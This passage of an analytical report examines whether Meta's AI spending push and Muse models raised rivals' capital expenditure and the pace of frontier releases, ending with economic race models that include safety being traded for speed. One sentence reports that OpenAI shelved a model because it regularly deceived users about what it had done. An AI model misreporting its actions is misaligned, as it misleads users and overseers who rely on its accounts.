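These budgets cover more than AI. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft's early figure covers only AI data centres and a different twelve-month period, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

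The most widely quoted figure for Meta's 2026 spending is $145 billion, the top of the company's forecast range. In *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, Forlini (2026) describes this as a rise of 101% on 2025, when Meta spent $72.2 billion (Meta, 2026). The midpoint of the October forecast, $140 billion, would be a rise of 94%.

Meta's forecasts also show how much of the increase came before the push. On 30 April, more than five weeks before news of the Scale talks broke, Meta raised its 2025 spending forecast to $64–72 billion because it wanted more data centres for AI and expected to pay more for hardware (Meta, 2025). Three months later, with MSL already running, it only narrowed the range (Meta, 2025). It expected spending to grow by a similar dollar amount in 2026, to roughly $100 billion.

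The larger change began in October 2025, when Meta told investors that spending growth in 2026 would be "notably larger". In January 2026 it forecast spending of $115–135 billion, citing MSL and its core business. The plan for 2026 grew by about $40 billion between July 2025 and October 2026. About $10 billion of that came in April 2026, when Meta (2026) raised its forecast mainly because of higher component prices, which add no computing capacity.

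Meta's spending grew faster in percentage terms before the push. In the first half of 2025 it spent $30.7 billion, 102% more than a year earlier. If spending had kept growing at that rate from its 2024 level of $39.2 billion, it would have reached about $160 billion in 2026, more than Meta now plans. Growth that fast is hard to sustain, and the annual increase in dollars did get larger, from $33 billion in 2025 to a planned $68 billion in 2026. But rivals who followed Meta's accounts would have seen that its spending was already doubling before it hired Alexandr Wang.

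Meta's capital expenditure also excludes part of what its partners spend on building data centres for it. Fitzgerald notes that Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Its partners must fund the remaining $33 billion or so.

### OpenAI and Stargate

OpenAI announced Stargate on 21 January 2025, almost five months before Meta's deal with Scale AI. OpenAI and its partners, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion.

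Stargate was also a much less firm commitment than a company's spending forecast for the current year. Its planned spending averaged $125 billion a year, nearly ten times OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, so most of the money had to come from partners, lenders and future customers.

OpenAI's spending plans grew after Meta's push. In November 2025, Sam Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. That yearly average was 40% higher than Stargate's, although the two totals cover different sets of agreements and are only loosely comparable. Altman attributed the commitments to expected demand. Meta may have added to his sense of urgency, but since January 2025 he had already been willing to announce sums far beyond OpenAI's revenue.

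### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's spending commitments became public in September 2026, when Reuters reported on a confidential draft of its IPO prospectus. They totaled at least $518 billion over about a decade. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) breaks down the total by partner.

| Partner | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
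| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion | not given | Equipment leases that neither side can cancel except after a default |
| Google | at least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Similar to Google's |
| xAI | up to $84.5 billion | through 2029 | Anthropic can cancel most of it with 90 days' notice |
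| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Anthropic can cancel only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| AMD | over $20 billion | not given | More flexible |

The six amounts add up to $518 billion. Anthropic has to pay the Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft amounts, about $414 billion or 80% of the total, however little computing it uses. The xAI figure is a maximum, so Anthropic could spend well below $518 billion even if it meets every binding commitment.

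A month later the total was about $280 billion higher. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the public prospectus, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two totals come from different versions of the prospectus, and new contracts probably explain most of the difference. Most of the earlier amounts were fixed by contract, so revised estimates could hardly have raised them that much. A broader definition of a commitment, such as one that includes optional purchases, could explain some of the rest.

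The $518 billion and $800 billion totals cover several years, so they aren't directly comparable with Meta's $140 billion for a single year. Spread evenly over ten years, they come to about $52 billion and $80 billion a year. Both amounts are far more than the $7.3 billion the company spent on computing and infrastructure in 2025, but well below the budgets of the largest technology companies.

Adding Anthropic's contracts to those budgets would also count the same equipment twice. If Amazon builds a data centre for $10 billion and Anthropic rents it for ten years, the data centre appears in both Amazon's capital expenditure and Anthropic's commitments.

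Anthropic signed or expanded many of these agreements after Meta's push, but also after its own sales had grown rapidly. Revenue rose roughly twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, and kept growing quickly in 2026. Anthropic argued in the prospectus that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute".

Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports the company's warning that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do this. The warning is evidence of race pressure, but it applies to every company that might close the loop first, and in 2025 OpenAI and Google were much closer to doing so than Meta was.

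### What executives gave as the reason

Executives at the cloud companies mostly attributed their spending to customer demand. Alphabet cited demand for its cloud services when it raised its 2025 spending forecast from $75 billion to $85 billion in July 2025, a week before Meta gave its first indication of its 2026 spending. Microsoft had been saying since the start of 2025 that it could not meet demand.

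The explanations had changed little by October 2026. Amazon expected to spend most of its $220 billion on AWS, which it thought could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. It called this a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and told investors it could pay for the plan. Alphabet and Microsoft reported strong cloud growth, according to Miller (2026) in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, found strong demand and "monstrous" spending in all three companies' results.

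Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A company that cannot get enough data centres on time will spend less than it wants to, whatever its rivals do.

Neither Amazon nor Alphabet mentions Meta in the remarks Fitzgerald quotes, and he found that neither used the word "superintelligence" on its October call. Executives have good reasons to talk about customers instead of rivals, because investors would rather fund existing orders than a contest with competitors. But the customers were real, and Anthropic alone had a contract worth about $110 billion with each of Google and Amazon.

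Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases by the end of September 2026, along with $152 billion of leases that had not started and other obligations. These sums cover several years and include energy and inventory as well as computing equipment. Some of the inventory was for systems built on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which it had begun selling to other companies. These sales gave Google a reason unrelated to Meta to order more chips.

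### Rivals' spending against their earlier trend

Meta and the three rivals together spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. By Fitzgerald's figures, that was 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025 and equal to 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies about $114 billion for the 2025 quarter and $250 billion for 2024. These earlier totals can be used to estimate how far the three rivals departed from their previous path.

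The three companies other than Meta spent an average of $53 billion a quarter in 2024 and $95 billion in the third quarter of 2025, a growth rate of about 68% a year. That quarter began just after Zuckerberg founded MSL, but companies order chips and start buildings months before they pay for them, so most of the quarter's spending probably followed decisions made before June.

The three companies spent $175 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with the $160 billion they would have spent after another year of 68% growth. The table applies the same growth rate to each company. Microsoft's figures are the total minus the other two companies' figures.

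| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 on trend | Actual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $36 billion | $61 billion | $79 billion | +$18 billion |
| Alphabet | $24 billion | $40 billion | $51 billion | +$11 billion |
| Microsoft | $35 billion | $58 billion | $45 billion | −$13 billion |
| **All three** | **$95 billion** | **$160 billion** | **$175 billion** | **+$15 billion** |

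Together the rivals spent about 10% more than the trend. Amazon and Alphabet were far above it and Microsoft was far below, so the rivals did not respond uniformly to Meta. Late deliveries explain some of Microsoft's shortfall, but the $5 billion cut to its full-year forecast is too small to account for all of it.

The plans that the three announced in early 2025 were too low to be a good baseline, though using them gives a much bigger gap. They came to about $255 billion, 21% more than the three had spent in 2024. Another 21% increase would have brought spending to about $309 billion in 2026, and the three now expect to spend about $590 billion. But by the third quarter of 2025 they were already spending at a rate of $380 billion a year, and orders placed after June could have accounted for only part of that. If rivals did respond to Meta within weeks, the 68% trend includes some of their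 response and the 10% gap is too small.

Even a gap of 90% would not prove that Meta was responsible. Sales of AI services also grew faster than most people had expected in early 2025, which gave every cloud company a reason to build more. Component prices rose too, and a 10% increase for the same equipment could account for all of the smaller gap.

A small gap doesn't rule out an effect from Meta either, because spending that grows by 68% a year has to slow eventually, and without Meta it might have slowed in 2026. Showing this would require a group of similar companies that saw the same demand but did not compete with Meta, and no such group exists.

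### The argument that underspending is the greater risk

In September 2025, Zuckerberg defended Meta's budget by saying that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk if superintelligence arrived early. This followed from his decision, which he described to investors in July, to plan on the assumptions of the people who expected the fastest progress.

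Rivals had already made the same argument. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that investing too little in AI was a dramatically greater risk for Google than investing too much. Altman used a version of this argument in November 2025 to defend OpenAI's $1.4 trillion in spending commitments. Meta may have made its competitors act on the idea more boldly, but it did not introduce them to it.

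The argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a company is considering extra capacity. If demand turns out to be weak, it wastes an amount W. If demand is strong and it has not built, it loses an amount L in missed profit. Building is the better choice when the probability of strong demand is higher than

W ÷ (W + L)

The company would waste $50 billion if demand is weak and make $150 billion in profit if it is strong, so it should build if it thinks strong demand is at least 25% likely. Spending the money can therefore be the right decision even if the company thinks the boom will probably disappoint.

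A rival's spending can lower the probability of strong demand that a company needs to justify building. If a competitor is also building, customers who cannot get capacity will go there and may never come back. Suppose this raises the cost of having too little capacity from $150 billion to $350 billion. The threshold then falls to 12.5%, and a company that gave strong demand a 20% chance switches from waiting to building. Its new data centre puts the competitor in the same position, so both companies can raise their budgets without either becoming more optimistic about demand.

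Renting out spare capacity has a similar effect. If the company could recover $30 billion of the $50 billion by renting to others, the threshold would fall from 25% to about 12%. Meta's plan to sell computing capacity makes its own spending less risky for the same reason. But renting would offer the least protection in a general collapse in demand, when a company would need it most, because every developer would have spare capacity at once.

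A rival's spending can also make waiting more attractive, an effect usually missing from the argument. If rivals build too much, prices fall and a company without its own data centres can rent what it needs cheaply. If being short of capacity then costs only $50 billion, the threshold in the example rises to 50% and waiting looks much better. A rival's spending leads others to spend more only when customers are hard to win back or the first company to reach a new capability gains a lasting advantage.

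Meta had no cloud business in 2025, so AWS customers who could not get enough chips could not get them from Meta instead. Amazon and Microsoft faced much stronger competition from each other and from Google. Meta's data centres were a greater threat to Google's advertising and to consumer products such as ChatGPT, which account for only part of competitors' spending.

Available cash also limits how far the four companies can match each other's spending. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was $62.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. It was negative in the third quarter at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Meta's long-term debt rose from $28.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $83.7 billion in June 2026, according to Meta (2026). Investors still expected spending to rise. Gerut cites a forecast of $1.2 trillion for the sector's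 capital expenditure in 2027, and Amazon and Alphabet have both told investors that theirs will increase again that year.

### Meta's influence or shared demand

The table applies the tests of timing, earlier trend, stated motive and common cause to the main increases.

| Increase | Began after Meta's push? | Compared with the earlier trend | Reason given | Likely common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
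| Stargate | No | Does not apply | Not a response to the push | Does not apply |
| Alphabet's 2025 budget | Yes, from July 2025 | Well above its first plan | Cloud demand | Same demand at Amazon and Microsoft |
| OpenAI's $1.4 trillion | Mostly | No comparable earlier figure | Expected demand | Growth in use of AI |
| Amazon's 2026 budget | Yes | Above | AWS customers | AI developers and businesses renting more |
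| Alphabet's 2026 budget | Yes | Above | AI investment and cloud growth | The same, plus outside sales of its chips |
| Microsoft's 2026 budget | Yes | Below | Cloud demand, limited by late deliveries | The same shortage of capacity |
| Anthropic's contracts | Mostly | Far above its past spending | Scarce compute and fear of losing to rivals | Its own sales growth |

The best argument that Meta influenced its competitors' spending starts with the order of events. In July 2025, Meta told investors that it planned another large spending increase for 2026, and three months later it said the increase would be even larger. Amazon and Alphabet then gave their own 2026 forecasts, both far above what they had spent the year before. By the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's spending was growing 118% a year and Alphabet's 114%, compared with 80% for Meta. Neither company mentioned Meta, but that does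 little to weaken the argument.

Meta could also have raised its rivals' budgets without any of them imitating it. Its large orders for chips and outside capacity gave other buyers a reason to reserve supplies earlier and for longer. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments would be a sensible precaution when a company with Meta's money was signing contracts for the early 2030s. If this explanation is right, Meta mainly changed the timing of its rivals' commitments, and some of their apparently new spending in 2026 would otherwise have come in 2027 or 2028.

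Unlike Meta's influence, shared demand can explain why the three rivals behaved so differently. All three saw Meta's announcements, but only Amazon and Alphabet raised their spending above the trend. These two also had the largest cloud contracts with Anthropic, worth about $110 billion each, compared with $31 billion for Microsoft. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Microsoft also had OpenAI as a customer. But a customer that must pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it gives a company a much more direct reason to build than a competitor's earnings call does.

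Shared demand for computing also fits Meta's own behavior. Its spending was already doubling before the push, and its July 2025 forecast for 2026 was fairly restrained. It raised that forecast in the autumn because it needed more computing than it had expected a quarter earlier. Other companies were finding at the same time that they, too, needed more than they had expected.

Demand therefore better explains most of the increase. If Meta were responsible for the entire $15 billion gap in the third quarter of 2026, it would have raised its rivals' spending by about 10%. Higher component prices and Anthropic's orders must account for some of the gap, so Meta's effect is more likely to have been a few percent. That would still be several billion dollars a quarter, more than Meta probably paid all the researchers it recruited in the summer of 2025.

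## Meta's new models and how rivals responded

For most of the first year of its superintelligence push, Meta had no model that could take customers from the leading developers. Muse Spark came out on 8 April 2026, almost ten months after the Scale deal. It was Meta's first release since Llama 4, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) describes the interval between the two as "roughly a year of relative quiet". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept releasing better models during the ten months after the deal. They may have expected a release from Meta, but they had no new Meta model to respond to.

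From July to October 2026, Meta released a new flagship about once a month. If its models put pressure on rivals, the effect should appear only after April 2026 and be strongest in the autumn.

### How one company's model can speed up another's

A competing model can lead a developer to release its own sooner, because the developer may lose customers every week it waits. Suppose a developer has a finished model and is deciding how long to test it. The first week of testing is worth $10 million, because it catches the worst faults, and each further week is worth $1 million less than the one before. Each week of delay costs $4 million in sales. The developer should test for six weeks, since the sixth week is worth $5 million and the seventh only $4 million, which is no more than the delay costs. If a rival launches a similar product and starts taking customers, a week of delay might cost $7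 million instead, and the developer would stop testing after three weeks.

The public then gets the same model three weeks early, with less testing. An early release like this does not make later models better or faster to build. Competition speeds up development in a lasting way only if it changes how much research a developer does or how soon the developer starts on the next model.

The threat to each rival also depends on who its customers are. Muse Spark was at first available only in Meta's own products, so it could draw users from ChatGPT but could not replace Claude at a software company that paid Anthropic for access. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta opened its first paid service for developers in July, which made such a replacement possible.

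Developers can also learn which methods work by studying a rival's new model. Meta's Llama models were useful for this because anyone could download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Meta kept Muse Spark's weights private, so rivals could study its answers but not the model itself. In August, Meta released a separate open model, Muse Glimmer, under a licence with almost no restrictions. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Meta disclosed more about its methods for this model than it had for Llama 4 Maverick. Smaller developers probably gained most from the release, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already ahead of Meta.

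### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

The most consistent independent scores come from Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and agentic work (multi-step tasks in which a model uses tools). Meta often gave the firm early access to its models, but the firm ran the tests itself, which matters after the controversy over Llama 4's benchmark scores.

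The index has changed several times. Muse Spark's score fell from 52 to 43 when Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests in June, and a later revision cut Muse Spark 1.3's score from 62 to 37, although neither model had got worse. The scores below are from the time of each release, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows. The lag is the estimated time since a public model first reached about the same level.

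| Meta model | Release in 2026 | Meta's score | Leading rival's score | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | 52 | Three models ahead | Less than 4 months |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | 51 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | At least 3 months |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 54 | 61 (Claude Opus 5) | About 3½ months |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | 61 | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) | Just under 3 months |
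| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | Probably less than 10 weeks |

The first lag estimate compares Muse Spark with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out on 11 December 2025 and scored 51 on the same scale, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Muse Spark scored one point higher four months later. Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta MuseSpark Earns Independent Epoch AI Validation, Outranking GPT-5.2 on Reasoning* reports that Epoch AI's index also put Muse Spark above GPT-5.2, so the estimate does not depend on one firm's choice of tests.

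Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported that the model scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Artificial Analysis measured 39.9%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Meta's came from a "Contemplating" mode in which several agents work on a question in parallel. But Muse Spark was clearly weaker than GPT-5.4 at practical work, scoring 1427 to GPT-5.4's 1676 on a test of realistic office tasks.

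Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promoted Muse Spark 1.1 as a strong model "at very low cost" and that Meta did not compare it with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta had reason to avoid the comparison, since Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) placed the model level with GPT-5.4, which was already out when the first Muse Spark appeared, and nine points behind Claude Fable 5. Meta had improved its models a good deal in three months, but its competitors had also improved theirs.

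The August release, Muse Spark 1.2, was much better at agentic work. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) ranked it fifth on the office-task test and about equal overall to GPT-5.5, which was released in April.

With Muse Spark 1.3, Meta began to say that it had caught up with its rivals. *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang called the model "competitive" with Claude Fable 5.1 and "better than" GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) partly support these claims. The version on sale tied with GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 and was five points behind Fable 5.1. A stronger version scored 62, but only Meta's partners could use it. Meta had a clearer advantage on price, since running Artificial Analysis' index cost $0.55 per task with Muse Spark 1.3 and $0.95 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

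Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full followed in October. Wang told Fried they were "true frontier models" (*Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026), and test results support that description. Muse Wonder Full was two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index (Riley, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*, 2026). It passed 13.1% of the tasks in a demanding legal test, against 8.6% for GPT-6 Astra, the closest rival. Forlini reports that Vals, another independent testing firm, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity and near the top on several other tests.

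Meta's coding comparisons are less reliable. Muse Wonder Full beat Opus 5.5 57.5% to 46.3% on a test of very long programming jobs, but Meta warns in its documentation that the comparison was not controlled. On another test, in which a model must rebuild a program from scratch, Opus 5.5 won 70.5% to 59%.

The October lag is the roughest estimate in the table. Fable 5.1, the leader in September, came out after 5 August. Earlier leaders almost certainly scored below 56 on the October scale, because Muse Spark 1.3 had been within about a point of them and scores 37 on that scale. If so, no public model had reached Muse Wonder Full's level more than ten weeks earlier.

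Meta soon lost its position on the index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place in mid-November, which left at least two models above Muse Wonder Full. Google released Gemini 4 Neon a day later.

### The Muse assistant and OpenAI's Dots

In September Meta also launched Muse, a personal assistant that runs on its models, after delaying it for safety reasons. Muse can book travel or cancel a subscription for its user. It reached the top of Apple's app chart. On 29 September, OpenAI unveiled its own agents, called Dots. A Dot works in the background on a goal its user sets and contacts the user when it needs a decision.

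OpenAI's unveiling of Dots is the clearest public case of a rival appearing to react to a Meta product. Forlini (2026) presented Dots as a competitor to Muse in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, and two weeks later she wrote in Fortune that Muse had "compelled" OpenAI to unveil them. Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, called Dots "an answer to Meta's Muse".

Sam Altman described Dots differently, telling developers that they were the version of AI "we've always imagined" and comparing them to the assistants in films. An executive would be unlikely to credit a competitor when introducing a product, so his silence about Muse proves little, and the order of events is more informative.

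OpenAI was working on personal agents long before Muse appeared. In February 2026, more than seven months before Dots, it hired Peter Steinberger, creator of the popular open-source agent OpenClaw, and Altman said Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents", according to Fortune (2026). Neither Fried nor Forlini says when OpenAI started on Dots itself, so that work may have begun after the hire.

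OpenAI was also concerned about Grok Bot, an assistant from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The Information's *OpenAI Develops Features to Counter Grok Bot, Mulls Response to Meta’s Muse*, a newsletter that was online by 21 September, described OpenAI as already building features to counter Grok Bot but still considering a response to Muse. Eight days is very little time to go from considering a product to showing it on stage. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, guesses that OpenAI had been developing Dots for a while, knew that both rivals were close to launching, and tried to compete with both. Siegler is a commentator and had no inside information about this, but the guess fits the dates.

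The product also seems too complete to have been built in a few weeks. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and can use OpenAI's coding tools and a customer's other apps. When Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer gave one some of his own work, it declined a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and found the lease he needed for an insurance form, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

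OpenAI chose its annual developer conference for the launch. A source at the company told Forlini that teams had worked long hours in the preceding weeks and that OpenAI had frozen most major launches for two weeks so it could announce more than 20 products together. Only the long hours are a sign of pressure, because the freeze delayed some products.

Dots would also be an odd reply to Muse. Anyone can use a basic version of Muse for free, while OpenAI offered Dots only on its more expensive plans. Altman said to expect a product for billions of people "someday", so OpenAI had yet to release its closest equivalent to Muse. Siegler thinks the company had been turning away from consumers to compete with Anthropic for business customers. Meta was moving the other way, and on the day Dots launched it connected Muse to tools for small businesses.

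OpenAI held back its strongest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, despite Muse's success. It halted the model over safety concerns the day before the Dots launch, according to AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). The model had regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots ran on the older GPT-6 Astra instead.

Muse probably influenced how OpenAI presented Dots and how hard it worked in the last few weeks, but OpenAI would very likely have launched a similar agent in 2026 without Muse.

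### Cheaper models

Prices fell quickly after Meta entered the paid market, but the timing does not suggest that Meta was the main cause. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) found that models close to the frontier became two to three times cheaper in about a week in July. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost about $0.26 per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score for $0.21 and came out within the same two days, too soon for either company to have reacted to the other's price.

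In the autumn, OpenAI introduced GPT-6.1 Sol at a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra, which Forlini attributed to a price war with Anthropic. Meta improved its models from July to September but kept its prices unchanged, which must have made it harder for rivals to charge more. Meta is one of several companies putting this pressure on prices, and some of the cheapest are Chinese.

A price war has mixed effects on the pace of development. Lower prices attract more users, some of whom use the models for AI research. But a developer that earns less per task has less to spend on its next model.

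### OpenAI's "code red" over Google

OpenAI reacted far more strongly to Google than it has to Meta. Altman declared the eight-week "code red" in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, and told staff to set aside other projects and improve ChatGPT. OpenAI responded to Muse with a product it had probably already planned, released at an annual company event.

According to Aigazine, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within days of the code red, and the model matched Gemini 3 Pro on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use. OpenAI cannot have trained a new frontier model in that time, so the research was already done. The emergency may have brought the release date forward, as a developer might do by cutting its testing from six weeks to three.

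Google was a more serious threat to OpenAI than Meta was, because Gemini 3 was one of the best models available and competed directly for ChatGPT's users. Meta had spent billions by then but had no new model. Muse Spark ranked fourth when it was released. Fifteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and took the lead by three points, breaking a three-way tie with Anthropic and Google (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Competition from those two companies gave OpenAI enough reason to want a better model that month.

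Meta can advertise Muse on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to more people than the 1.2 billion who, according to Siegler, use ChatGPT each week. A free assistant with that reach could threaten OpenAI's consumer business, although Muse Spark's benchmark scores did not.

### The pace of the frontier

None of the Muse models ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index at release, so the top score among public models on each release date in the table would have been the same without them. Meta could therefore have accelerated the frontier only by making other developers move faster.

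Epoch AI's index is the better guide to the period before Muse Spark. Epoch found that progress sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15, but it dated the change to around April 2024, more than a year before Meta's push. It found a similar change in late 2024 in data from METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. Both changes came at about the time developers began training reasoning models.

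At 15 points a year, the frontier would have risen from about 141 in June 2025 to about 153.5 in April 2026. Muse Spark scored 154, and three models ranked above it on the Artificial Analysis index, so the frontier was probably somewhat above that projection. This rough comparison shows no sign of a sharp acceleration after Meta's hiring campaign, or of a slowdown while researchers were changing jobs.

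The top score on the Artificial Analysis index has risen rapidly since April. GPT-5.5 scored 55 on the summer scale. Anthropic's models raised the best score to 60 on 9 June and 61 on 24 July, and by early September its Fable 5.1 had beaten the previous leader by another three points. Anthropic's models accounted for the entire nine-point gain over about 19 weeks.

It is hard to tell whether this was faster than before, partly because the earlier scores were on an easier scale, on which models generally scored higher. In the 19 weeks up to GPT-5.5, the best score rose by at least four points, from GPT-5.2's 51 to at least 55. GPT-5.4 had scored at least 52, and GPT-5.5 beat the previous leaders by three. The true rise was probably larger.

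Even if progress did speed up after April, Meta is unlikely to be the cause. Anthropic made all the gains at the frontier, and it was the leading developer least threatened by Muse Spark, a consumer product that outside developers could not pay to use until July. Anthropic released Fable 5 two months after Muse Spark came out, so it had probably done most of the work before seeing Meta's model. More computing capacity, better training methods and the use of AI in AI research could all explain faster progress, and developers had reasons to pursue all three regardless of Meta.

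In early June, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models that scored above 50 on the index. Six weeks later, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers Z AI and Moonshot AI did too. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, six points more than Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Without Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have had three new competitors close behind them.

Four companies launched strong models within eight days that July, but the highest score did not change. Claude Fable 5 stayed first, though its lead shrank from four points to one. Competition was making near-frontier models cheaper and more common without making the best one better. Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Artificial Analysis wrote in November that Google was continuing "to accelerate its release cadence", but Gemini 4 Neon was only slightly better than the model before it.

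Rivals may still release models developed in response to Meta's. A developer that changed its research plans because of Muse Spark might need six months or more to train and test a new model, and one that waited for proof that Meta had caught up would not have started until September or October. Most models resulting from those decisions would appear in 2027.

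## Whether another well-funded developer raises race pressure

Economists have studied for decades whether adding one more company to a race to invent something makes the others work harder and the invention arrive sooner. Whether Meta's progress will make its rivals move faster is one case of that question.

In the simplest model, n companies pursue one goal, and each has a chance h per year of reaching it, however long it has already tried. The expected wait until the first success is

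1 ÷ (n × h)

If four companies each have a chance of 0.1 per year, the expected wait is 2.5 years. In a case of pure acceleration, a fifth company with the same chance cuts the wait to 2.0 years. In a case of pure reallocation, the fifth company only takes staff from the other four and total effort stays the same, so each of the five has a chance of 0.08 and the wait remains 2.5 years.

Meta was already in the race, so neither case quite describes it. Suppose it was the fifth company, with a chance of only 0.02 under its old management. The wait is then 2.38 years. If the push raised Meta's chance to 0.1 without changing the others' chances, the wait falls to 2.0 years. If losing staff to Meta also lowered the chance of each of the other four from 0.1 to 0.09, the wait falls only to 2.17 years.

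### How the existing companies react

The formula leaves out how the other companies would react, and theorists disagree about that. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) assumes that each company pays for its research at the start and that the first to succeed takes the whole prize. In that model, another rival lowers each company's chance of winning without lowering its research costs, so each company invests less. The invention still arrives sooner, because the newcomer's investment more than makes up for the cuts.

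In Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1980), companies instead pay as they go and stop when anyone wins. Another rival still makes each company less likely to win, but it also shortens the time each expects to keep paying, so each invests more.

The difference can be small. Suppose the prize is $100 billion, the discount rate is 10% a year, and a company's chance of success rises with the square root of its spending. Suppose also that, given their research costs, four companies would each choose a 0.1 chance of success.

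| How the four react to a fifth | Spending per company | Chance per year for each of the five | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | Unchanged | 0.100 | 2.00 years |
| Cost paid at the start (Loury) | Falls from $8.0 billion to $6.9 billion | 0.093 | 2.16 years |
| Cost paid until someone wins (Lee and Wilde) | Rises from $4.4 billion to $4.6 billion a year | 0.102 | 1.96 years |

With these numbers, it matters much more whether the fifth company's effort is new than how the other four react to it.

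Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, found conditions under which the number of research projects in a market, and the effort put into each, do not depend on the number of companies. Under those conditions, another developer's projects would replace projects that its rivals would have run.

Lee and Wilde's assumption fits AI development better than Loury's. Reinganum argued that a model of a research race should let companies adjust their spending as they learn how the race is going, and AI developers can do this because they revise their budgets every quarter, pay researchers every month and rent much of their computing capacity. Their long contracts look more like Loury's upfront cost. Anthropic, for example, must pay for most of its contracted capacity whether or not it uses it. But it can use that capacity to serve customers even if a rival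 reaches a new capability first, so it would not lose the whole investment.

In Lee and Wilde's model, companies respond to a newcomer by investing more because they save money when a rival wins and they can stop paying for research. Much of this saving is absent in AI, where a developer whose competitor releases a better model has to spend more on the next one. The model's result is therefore only weak evidence that Meta's presence made other developers raise their research budgets.

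### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) focuses on the chance that the invention causes a catastrophe, which none of these models includes. In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

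A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0, the team does not care who wins. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cost comes from the one race in n that it would have won anyway and now wins with a more dangerous AI. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

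s = µ ÷ (e × n)

as long as the result is below 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. Extra teams increase the danger because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by being careless.

With µ = 2 and hostility e = 1, four teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Adding a fifth team lowers the safety level to 0.4 and raises the risk to 60%. If hostility is only 0.5, four teams take no risks, but adding a fifth raises the risk of disaster to 20%.

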